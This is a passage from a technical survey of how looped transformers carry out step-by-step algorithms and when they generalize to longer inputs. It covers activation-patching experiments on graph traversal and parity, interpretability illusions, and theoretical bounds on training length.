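One model, "the matched model", follows the design of Fan and colleagues. It reinjects the input, ties the number of loops to the input's length, and gives its answer at an end mark after the last operation. Liang and colleagues call this matched recurrence. The other, "the decoupled model", embeds the input once and doesn't reinject it. During its training, each batch runs a random number of loops from 2 to 8, regardless of problem length, and at test time the user can choose any number.

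Both models have three shared layers with two attention heads each and no positional encoding. They also differ in normalization and in where they output the answer, so the comparison can't show which feature causes a difference in their behavior.

The decoupled model comes from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), whose models answered questions about a graph of 200 entities connected by 10 types of relation. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to name the entity at the end of the chain. The model has to store all 2,000 links in its weights because the graph isn't in the prompt. Looping helps because a fact stored in a shared layer is available in every loop, whereas an ordinary transformer that stores a fact only in its early layers can't look it up again later.

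Training started with single links and chains of two, and added longer chains whenever accuracy reached 95%. With no more loops than in training, the models failed on chains longer than those they had learned. Extra loops let them handle longer chains, but only if they had trained with more than four loops. After training on chains of up to 12 links, the model trained with six loops could handle 14 links, while the models trained with eight loops and with random loop counts could each handle 19.

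As the number of loops grew, the model's preference for the right answer rose to a peak and then declined, although the decline was slower after training with random loop counts. Kohli and colleagues found that reinjecting the input did not solve this problem. They stop the loops only when the model's answer has almost stopped changing and the model is confident in it, because the first condition alone often ended the loops too early.

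### Three tasks and three tools

Liang and colleagues used three tasks that each require applying a list of operations to a starting state. The input contains only the starting state and the operations, so the model has to learn the transition rule during training.

- In polynomial iteration, the state is a number modulo M, and operation x turns state s into s·x + 1. With M = 11 and a starting state of 3, the operations 2 and 5 give 7 and then 3.
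- In finite-state composition, each operation is one of 8 or 16 random functions on 16 or 32 states. Some functions only rearrange the states, while others send several states to the same one.
- Graph traversal is a version of the task of Kohli and colleagues with 100 entities. Every relation is a permutation, so no two entities lead to the same one.

Training inputs had up to 12 tokens (a starting state and at most 11 operations), and only the final state had a label. Most of the analysis concerns graph traversal.

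The simplest tool applies the model's own output layer to the hidden vector at any position after any loop, to show which entity the model would name there. To test whether the network uses that information, the researchers used activation patching, which swaps hidden vectors between examples or between loops. If a vector from another example carries the running state, the model should continue from that example's state, and the researchers can calculate the expected output.

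When a hidden vector differs in a consistent way before and after some event, the third tool tests whether that difference itself changes what the network does next. The researchers average the difference, scale it to a typical size, and add the resulting fixed vector to a hidden vector or subtract it.

### A fixed state and a moving pointer

In loop k, the matched model works as follows:

1. The end mark holds the entity reached after k − 1 operations.
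2. Attention from the end mark concentrates on operation k.
3. The shared layers apply this operation and overwrite the old entity with the new one.
4. Meanwhile, the token for operation k + 1 attends to the token for operation k, which helps to pass the turn along.

On inputs of 15 tokens, the output layer gave the right entity after every loop when applied to the end mark's vector, but almost never when applied to the operation tokens' vectors. Liang and colleagues confirmed that the network uses this entity by replacing the end mark's vector with one from another example. At operation 14, beyond the 11 operations in training, the model then applied the original input's next operation to the other example's entity in 95.2% of cases.

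The model has no positional encoding, so it needs another way to find the next operation. Each operation token's vector changes after its turn, which marks the operation as used. Liang and colleagues compared each token's vector in the loop that uses it with its vector two loops later, and averaged the differences over operations 5 to 11. The resulting direction distinguishes operations that are ready for use from those already used.

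They then tested this direction at operation 14 in 20-token inputs. Replacing that token's vector with its later one, as if the model had already used the token, reduced accuracy on the resulting entity to 9.4%. Adding the direction to the later vector restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without intervention, while adding a random direction of the same size left it at 9.4%. In a related test with the later vector, the model skipped operation 14 and applied operation 15 in 93.1% of cases.

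A direction estimated within the training range therefore works beyond it. The estimate and the test used the same 64 chains, so the result shows transfer to later positions but not to new problems.

The turn passes between neighbours, so the distance it crosses each time doesn't grow with the input. When the researchers blocked attention between neighbouring operation tokens past position 11, average accuracy on the later states fell from 84.0% to 0.6%, while the earlier states stayed mostly correct. Models trained separately on another graph, polynomials modulo 11 and finite-state composition were organized the same way, although they used different attention heads.

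### A state that moves along the sequence

The decoupled model uses the token of operation k to store the entity reached after k operations. Each token combines the entity stored at its left neighbour with its own operation. The solved part of the sequence grows by one or two positions per loop, much like the running parity in Labovich's fixed-point example. On chains of 14 operations, the output layer still assigned 90–92% probability to the correct entities at positions 12 and 13.

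To test whether later steps use these entities, the researchers replaced the vector at position 5 with one from a chain that had the same operations but a different starting entity. The final answer matched the other chain's in 73.4% of examples. Without the swap, the model was right in 85.9%. Swapping the vector at position 12 changed the next entity to match the other chain's in 56% of examples. These figures probably understate the effect, because the swap itself also impairs the model. Even when both chains had the same entity at position 12, the swap cut the probability of the right next entity from 0.745 to 0.344.

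The next token cannot always use an entity that the output layer can read. Liang and colleagues copied the vector for the second entity to the edge of the solved part and measured how well the next token applied its operation to it. The correct result got a probability of 65.0% with a newly computed vector but 3.8% with an old one, taken five loops later. The output layer still read the correct entity from the old vector in 96.9% of cases. Adding the average difference between new and old vectors to an old vector raised the probability to 69.8%, and subtracting it from a new vector lowered it to 3.1%.

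Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, found a related separation on semiautomata with up to 32 inputs, whose transition tables are in the prompt. Their model reinjects the input and was trained with one loop per operation, like the matched model. But it computes the state at position k in loop k, so the state moves along the sequence as in the decoupled model. It answers at the last operation, without an end mark. Where the answer is due may therefore affect which mechanism a model learns, but no experiment has varied this alone.

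In ten of these models, the researchers replaced a single vector at position 8 with one from another input. All 24 later states then matched those of the other input in each of the 237 pairs that could show a difference. But the models soon stopped giving correct answers. In a related set of three models trained only on final answers, accuracy was 100% at loop 32 and 22.3% at loop 64. Labelling one randomly chosen position per example instead of the last one raised accuracy at loop 64 to 99.8%.

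Even in models that retained their answers well, a position's vector was not ready for reuse when its answer first appeared. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues froze each position as soon as its answer appeared, final accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%. Freezing it four loops later did no harm. A stopping rule that freezes each position as soon as its answer is readable would therefore break the later computation.

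### Why both models fail on longer inputs

The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on graph traversal, with 64 chains tested at each length. The matched model ran its usual number of loops, but the researchers chose the best loop count for the decoupled model after seeing the results, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Operations | Matched model | Decoupled model, best loop count |
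|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100 | 96.9 |
| 19 | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| 29 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

A constant error rate per operation can't explain this decline. If the matched model's 70.3% accuracy at 19 operations came from such a rate, the model would still solve about 58% of chains with 29 operations.

Liang and colleagues traced one cause to the end mark by comparing chains of 29 operations with their first 19. Operation tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the first 19 have the same hidden vectors in both inputs, and only the end mark can attend to the ten extra operations. In the long input, the model got only 5.5% of the entities right after operations 12 to 19. When the researchers replaced the end mark's vector before a loop with the one from the short input, accuracy after that loop averaged 83.6%, close to the short input's 84.0%.

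Operations that aren't due yet therefore disturb the state at the end mark. This resembles the leakage that Huang, Wen and colleagues describe, where many irrelevant tokens each receive a little attention, although Liang and colleagues did not test that explanation. In a separate set of chains with 29 operations, every run made an error, and the first error came, on average, in about the eighth loop, well within the training range.

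The marks also fade at later operations. The difference between ready and used operations, measured along a fixed direction, stays near 28 up to operation 15, then falls to 16.1 at operation 21 and 9.1 at operation 23. The matched model normalizes its hidden state in every loop, so the fading is probably not caused by the growth in hidden-state size that PAR corrects.

In the decoupled model, the entities become less reliable later in the chain. Across 512 chains, the right entity's peak probability averaged 0.98 at operation 5 and 0.71 at operation 16. Even when the model was confident about entity 16, the next entity averaged only 0.78. More loops don't fix this, and on chains of 19 operations, accuracy fell from 40.6% after 15 loops to 23.4% after 30.

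Neither model recovers well from mistakes. In another test of the matched model on 64 chains of 19 operations, 21 runs made an error before the last intermediate state. Two of them later produced a correct intermediate entity, but none stayed correct from then on, and only one gave the right final answer. Liang and colleagues attribute this to how each model stores its state. The matched model overwrites the previous entity, so it can't go back and repeat a step. The decoupled model keeps the earlier entities, but they may be too old to use.

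### Right answers without every intermediate state

Liang and colleagues then checked whether models that succeed on longer inputs go through the correct intermediate states. They first varied the settings of each task and recorded which models generalized to longer inputs.

| Task | Settings tested | Matched model succeeded | Decoupled model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, prime modulus | 11, 19, 29 | 11 only | none |
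| Polynomial, composite modulus | 25, 30, 35, 40, 50 | all | all but 50 |
| Composition, 8 functions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Composition, 16 functions | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Graph traversal | 6 | 6 | 3 |

In the successful matched models, the output layer could decode nearly all the intermediate states on graph traversal, polynomials modulo 11 and the easier composition tasks. The earlier states were hard to decode, and the correct state became clear only in the last few loops, on polynomials modulo 50 and on a composition task with 16 states and 16 functions, where 8 of the functions were not permutations. The decoupled model also gave correct answers on a composition task, though many of its intermediate states were barely decodable.

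The explanation is that in some tasks, earlier inputs can stop affecting the answer. Modulo 50, the operation 10 sends both 3 and 8 to 31, so which of the two came before no longer matters. The effect of an old state on the final answer is multiplied by every later operation, so it disappears once the product of those operations is divisible by 50. If the operations are drawn uniformly from 0 to 49, the product of the last 20 is divisible by 50 in about 94% of sequences. A model that used only those 20 would therefore be right at least that often, however long the input was.

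Multiplying by a nonzero number modulo a prime never merges two states. The updates in parity, object swapping, and graph traversal with permutations don't either. In these tasks, a model that stops distinguishing between two states will sometimes be wrong.

The earlier study *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found the same contrast in models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written text. Performance on polynomial iteration dropped sharply when the modulus was prime. With modulus 41, the final state could also no longer be read during the hidden reasoning steps.

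Kohli and colleagues found such a shortcut by accident. In an earlier version of their graph, the same relation could lead from different entities to the same one. Models trained on chains of up to 40 links seemed to solve chains of 80. To find out how, they replaced hidden vectors one at a time in a 60-link example. Only the last few relations had much effect on the answer, so the model was guessing the final entity from those. The researchers rebuilt the graph from permutations to rule this out.

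Whether a task merges states doesn't fully explain whether a model learns it. The matched model learned modulus 11 but not 19 or 29, although none of the three allows this shortcut. A state that the output layer can't read may still be present in another form, so weak readouts alone don't prove that a model skipped a step.

### What decides what each loop does

The experiments so far show that a loop's effect depends on the hidden state that enters it. Wu and colleagues tested this directly with their graph models, which follow arrows from node to node. They froze a model after six loops and trained a small linear layer to adjust the hidden state before one more loop. With one version of the layer, the extra loop moved the answer one node further in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without the layer. With another version, the same frozen loop moved the answer two nodes further in 98.2%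 of cases.

The hidden state determines this choice largely through attention. Using the attention weights from a two-node run in a one-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The opposite swap raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. This control did not last when the one-node layer was reused. Accuracy fell to 56.3% by the third extra loop and to about 10%, the level of chance, by the eighth.

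How a model is trained affects which moves the added layer can produce. In models trained with a label for every step, the layer could produce one-node moves 100% of the time but two-node moves only 13.2% of the time. In models trained on final answers alone, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%.

The number of loops in training also matters. *Inside the Loop* reports that looped models spread the steps of a task over the available loops. An ordinary 32-layer transformer that solved the same task showed no intermediate results in its first 25 layers, then all of them between layers 26 and 30. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) likewise attributes the pace at which models work through the steps to training pressure, not to recurrence. It distinguishes models by whether the number of loops they need stays constant, grows with the logarithm of the input length, or grows in proportion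 to it.

The pace matters a lot for parity, because the answer should appear exactly at loop n. In the parity models of Wu and colleagues, the best loop drifted away from n on long strings. A similar linear layer, trained on strings of 20 to 40 bits, reduced this drift in two of the three models.

In the model where the layer helped most, it moved the best loop at around 60 bits from loop 59 to the requested loop 60. On strings of 505 to 1,000 bits, however, this model's accuracy at loop n was 36.4% with the layer and 47.6% without it. In the other model with less drift, the layer raised accuracy at loop n on strings of 101 to 500 bits from 35.3% to 55.7%, but with the layer the answer drifted toward earlier loops instead of later ones.

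## What accuracy at the training lengths shows about a learned algorithm

Near-perfect accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings does not show that a network has learned a particular algorithm, even if its attention patterns or hidden vectors match what that algorithm would produce. Claims about learned algorithms often rest on these two kinds of evidence, but several models in the earlier sections looked convincing at their training lengths and then failed on longer inputs. A small parity example shows why this evidence is not enough.

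### Two functions that agree up to 65 ones

Let f be the parity of the number of ones in a string. Let g equal f on strings with at most 65 ones, and 1 on strings with more. Above 65 ones, g is still right on odd counts, but on even counts, starting at 66, it gives 1 instead of 0.

Suppose g gives the correct parity when a string has at most 65 ones and answers 1 when it has more. On strings of 100 fair bits, g is wrong only if the number of ones is even and at least 66. This happens in about 6 strings out of 10,000, so g is 99.94% accurate, and a test on 1,000 new strings would find no mistake 55% of the time. On strings of 200 fair bits, the number of ones is almost always above 65, so g nearly always answers 1 and is right about half the time. Its accuracy also falls to about half at length 100 if each bit is 1 with probability 90%.

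A larger test set doesn't solve the problem. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 new strings, its error rate on such strings is probably below 0.03%. But if g's limit were 75 ones instead of 65, g would fail on fewer than one in 10 million uniformly random 100-bit strings.

Looking inside the network at these lengths may not help either. Suppose one network computes f and another computes g, both by averaging the bits and converting the average into an answer. In both, attention spreads evenly over the string, and a probe can read the count and the parity from the hidden vectors, so neither observation can tell the two networks apart.

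### Three separate claims

"The network has learned parity" can mean three different things:

- **Accuracy on this distribution:** the network is right on strings like those in training. Testing on new strings of the same kind measures this directly.
- **The same function:** the network gives the automaton's answer at every length. The function g has high accuracy at length 100 but fails this condition.
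- **The same procedure:** the network reaches its answer in a particular way, for example by updating a state once per bit.

A network can compute the right function without following the step-by-step procedure. For example, if its attention supplied the exact number of ones at any length, a single sine unit could compute the parity directly from that number, with no intermediate parities. A network can also follow the expected procedure on short inputs but compute the wrong function on long ones. The looped graph model of Liang and colleagues applied one operation per loop, but the signal that marked operations as used faded on long inputs.

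### Simplified networks that stop matching the original

Researchers often explain a network by simplifying it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its hidden vectors vary most and describing what those directions encode. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified networks still behave like the originals on unfamiliar inputs.

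In one experiment, two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer were trained on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and a nesting depth of up to 10. The models had to predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket. They were perfect on new strings whose brackets opened and closed in the same pattern as a training string, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on more deeply nested strings.

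The models also seemed easy to explain. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used these depths to find the latest unmatched opening bracket, much like a hand-written algorithm for this task. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways and compared each version with the original.

| Simplification | Strings with familiar patterns | Unfamiliar strings |
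|---|---|---|
| Keep only the main directions of the queries and keys | With four directions, nearly 100% of predictions matched | Many predictions differed, even on new patterns that the original handled almost perfectly |
| Replace each query and key with the nearest of a few typical vectors | Close match | Worse match on new patterns and greater depths |
| Give all attention to the highest-scoring bracket | Close match | Close match on new patterns, but slightly more accurate than the original at greater depths |

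The first two simplified networks made the original look less capable on new inputs than it was, and the third made it look more capable. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the few main directions capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These features are often enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings, but new patterns require finer distinctions.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified model's predictions matched the original model's less often on other programming languages than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one head, which seemed to copy such words, reduced the match to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages.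 More deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap.

All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They derived the directions and typical vectors for the bracket models from 1,000 training strings, so including unusual strings might narrow the gap. But choosing those strings would require knowing in advance which unusual inputs matter.

### What attention patterns leave open

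A program that reads brackets usually keeps a list of the open ones and removes the latest when it reads the matching closing bracket. A transformer that works this way might attend mainly to the latest unmatched bracket. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a two-layer transformer can handle nested brackets of limited depth at any length even if its attention spreads evenly over all earlier brackets, so this pattern isn't necessary.

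Their proof relies on a cancellation. In the string "[()", the round brackets no longer affect which closing bracket may come next. If their contributions to the attention output are exact opposites, they cancel, leaving only the contribution of the open square bracket. Normalization then restores this remaining signal to full size, so it doesn't fade as the string grows. Wen and colleagues call the cancellation requirement the balance condition. Under mild assumptions, a network whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth must meet this condition to be optimal at every length. In practice, models with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy.

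Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer models on strings shorter than 28 symbols, with two bracket types and a depth of at most four. Every model reached at least 97% accuracy on similar strings. To see whether the models used the same attention pattern, the researchers trained 40 from different random starts and compared their second-layer attention on one 16-symbol string. For each pair of models, they summed the squared differences between the attention weights, so identical patterns would score 0. The average was 2.20 with a positional encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. The models' attention patterns therefore differed from one another almost as much as random ones, even though all the models were accurate.

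Some of the differences in attention may not have affected the output, so the models did not necessarily use 40 different algorithms. The variation also fell to 0.24 when the first layer was fixed to pass on only each bracket's type and depth. Much of the variation therefore came from the first layer's freedom to pass on other information.

Differences between models that did not show at the training lengths appeared on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times as long. Among models with the fixed first layer, those that violated the balance condition more were less accurate on long strings. Wen and colleagues also added a penalty for changing predictions when a block of matched brackets came before the string. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. The balance condition, which depends on the whole computation, was therefore more useful for predicting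 accuracy on long strings than the appearance of an attention pattern.

Inspecting a single weight matrix has a similar weakness. Wen and colleagues prove that deleting weights from one large random transformer can produce two transformers that behave differently, while leaving any chosen matrix identical in both. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such pairs. Wen and colleagues also stress that readable attention patterns can occur and that their results don't contradict work that traces a computation through a whole network.

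### When short training strings are enough

Short strings can sometimes determine a function at every length if the learner chooses from a restricted set of functions. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* proves this for a learner that receives the correct label for every string up to some length and picks the automaton with the fewest states that fits them all. If the true automaton has c states, strings of length up to 2c − 2 are enough.

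Parity has two states, so the bound is two. The learner sees seven strings, including the empty one:

1. The empty string gives 0 and the string 1 gives 1, so the automaton needs at least two states, even and odd.
2. The string 0 gives 0, so a 0 leaves the even state unchanged. The string 1 shows that a 1 changes even to odd.
3. The string 10 gives 1, so a 0 leaves the odd state unchanged. The string 11 gives 0, so a 1 changes odd back to even.

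These are all four transition rules, so the learner has identified parity at every length. The bound grows quickly for larger automata. Suppose an automaton tracks five objects that two operations can put in any order, and it has to say whether the objects are back in their original order. It needs 120 states, so the bound is 238 operations, and there are about 10^72 strings up to that length.

The training data for Liu and colleagues' transformers contained all the information this learner needs to identify parity. Every position was labelled, so the first two bits of the training strings covered every one- and two-bit case. The transformers still failed on longer strings because gradient descent doesn't minimize the number of states in the automaton. The idealized learner would reject the function g, which fits the same short strings but needs 66 states as an automaton. For a transformer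 whose first layer averages the bits, a lookup table for the count may be easier to learn than a repeated update.

Bounds for transformers have to restrict the network. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* covers networks without positional encodings whose numbers come from a fixed finite set. For these networks, an automaton that runs alongside the trained network and the correct one, recording whether their outputs have ever differed, never returns to a state it has left. If its longest chain of states has length C, any disagreement must appear on some string of up to C symbols.

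The paper also covers networks that make a few mistakes on random strings. If they train on strings of up to K symbols, where s is the number of different symbols and ε is the error rate, the condition is

K ≥ s · (C + log(1/ε) + √(log²(1/ε) + 2C · log(1/ε))).

With two symbols, C = 20 and an error rate of 1%, K is 78. A network in this class that is wrong on at most 1% of random strings of up to 78 symbols is therefore wrong on less than 3% at any greater length. By contrast, g is wrong on 0.06% of strings at length 100 and half at length 200. The theorem doesn't apply when g is used to compute parity, because no network in this class can compute parity at every length.

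Strings of exactly C symbols can also suffice in principle, but an enormous number of them is required. For training strings of length K over s symbols, the paper's error bound is inversely proportional to the number of strings times the chance of at least C successes in K trials, each with probability 1/s. With two symbols and C = 20, that chance is about one in a million for K = 20 and 56% for K = 40, so doubling the length cuts the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 590,000. The practical difficulty is the size of C. Its formulas grow exponentially, either with the size of each attention head or with the number of layers and symbols, so the training lengths they give are impossibly long for anything like a language model.

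*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* allows positional information and a small error in the output. For one-layer networks, the sufficient training length grows in proportion to

L² Δ⁷ |Σ|⁶ τ² / ε²,

unless the precision of attention requires an even greater length. Here L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the repeating position pattern, |Σ| is the number of symbols, τ is the distance the network can look back by position, and ε is the allowed error. Halving the allowed error quadruples this length, and doubling the period multiplies it by 128.

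In the paper's experiments, the error of one- and two-layer models levelled off as the test strings grew, and training on longer strings lowered that level. The one-layer tasks depended on proportions, such as the balance between two symbols, so a short string could represent a long one. The paper also notes that any such guarantee requires short and long inputs to be similar in some way, because no training length is enough if long strings contain symbols that never occur in short ones.

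### No general formula for the training length

C-RASP is a counting language used to predict which tasks transformers carry over to longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can take the size of a C-RASP program and compute a training length that is always sufficient, even for programs of depth two.

If such an algorithm existed, a computer could decide whether any two C-RASP programs always give the same answers by comparing them on every string up to the computed length. But for any equation in whole numbers, such as x · y = z, some program accepts only strings whose symbol counts solve the equation, and accepts at least one string for every solution. Comparing it with a program that accepts nothing would show whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can decide this, so the algorithm can't exist.

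A sufficient training length exists for every program size, but it grows faster than any computable function. Restricted programs have computable bounds. For simple one-layer programs, such as one that checks for a majority, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* proves a bound proportional to the square of the largest constant in the program. For a fragment of C-RASP equivalent to fixed-precision transformers, the sufficient length grows exponentially with program size, and some programs require this much. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* proves that, for this fragment, the number of training strings also needs to grow only exponentially with program size, an exponential improvement on the previous bound.

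Researchers find the threshold by trial and error. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* recounts a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits. Models trained on 30 digits could add 60-digit numbers, and more data past a critical amount made little difference.

### What training-length accuracy is good for

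A shortcut can be an exact solution within its range. A parity network with a complete table for counts of ones from 0 to 100 computes parity on inputs of up to 100 bits. However, high accuracy on uniformly random bits doesn't show that the table is complete.

No experiment can by itself prove that a network computes parity at all lengths, because some other function agrees with parity up to the longest tested length and differs at the next. This applies equally to a recurrent network that is perfect at 500 bits and a transformer that is perfect at 40. Longer tests are useful because they rule out specific alternatives. Success on 200 fair bits would rule out g, and success on 500 would rule out any table that ends near 200. A finite test can prove more only when a theorem restricts the possible functions and the trained network satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

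A model that succeeds on longer inputs hasn't necessarily learned a step-by-step procedure either. The uniform-attention network of Wen and colleagues works on bracket strings of any length with only two layers, so it can't process the brackets one after another. In tasks where different states can merge, a model may also succeed by using only the last few inputs.

### Checks that separate the alternatives

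A check provides evidence for one algorithm over another only if the two would give different results on it. The table shows what a model's success on each check would rule out.

| Check | What success rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed inputs of the training length, such as 90% ones | A table that is reliable only near the typical count | A complete table for that length |
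| Accuracy at each count separately, including rare counts | Failures that an average over all strings hides | Errors at counts that need longer strings |
| Longer inputs | Limits from positions, counts or depth within the tested lengths | Limits at greater lengths, and a procedure other than the expected one |
| Several training runs | Success that depends on one lucky start | Different procedures in different runs |
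| Causal interventions | An explanation built on information the network doesn't use | Different behaviour on inputs outside the experiment |

Skewed inputs are the easiest check because they keep the length and positions the same. To test rare counts, the researcher has to construct strings with the chosen number of ones, because random sampling would almost never produce them. A fair 100-bit string has exactly 80 ones about four times in 10 billion. Reporting accuracy for each count also helps, because the alternating errors that Anil and colleagues found outside the training range look like ordinary guessing when averaged.

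A network that fails on longer inputs doesn't compute the intended function at those lengths, but it takes another experiment to find out which part failed. The network might have the right update rule but fail to find the next operation.

A few training runs can easily miss a common failure. If 30% of runs fail on longer inputs, there is a 34% chance that three runs all succeed and a 3% chance that ten do. Among the looped addition models of Kuo and colleagues, runs with similar accuracy at the training lengths can differ greatly on longer inputs.

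Causal interventions come closest to testing the procedure itself, but interventions on only typical inputs miss the same differences that accuracy misses. At typical counts, copying in the hidden vector of a string with one more 1 should flip the output whether the network computes f or g. Going from 65 ones to 66 distinguishes the two, because f changes from 1 to 0 while g stays at 1. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by also patching their graph model beyond its training range.

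Researchers also disagree about what a successful intervention proves. Some methods search for a part of the hidden vector that changes the output as predicted when it is swapped between two inputs. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that these searches can produce "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method.

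Researchers can also test an explanation of a network the way they test the network itself, as Friedman and colleagues did. They can turn the explanation into a program or a simplified network, run it on skewed, rare and longer inputs, and compare its answers with the original network's on each input, including those the original gets wrong. An explanation based on counting should predict which counts the network gets wrong. If it predicts the correct parity, 0, for a string of 66 ones and the network outputs 1, the explanation is wrong for that string, however well it fits the training lengths.
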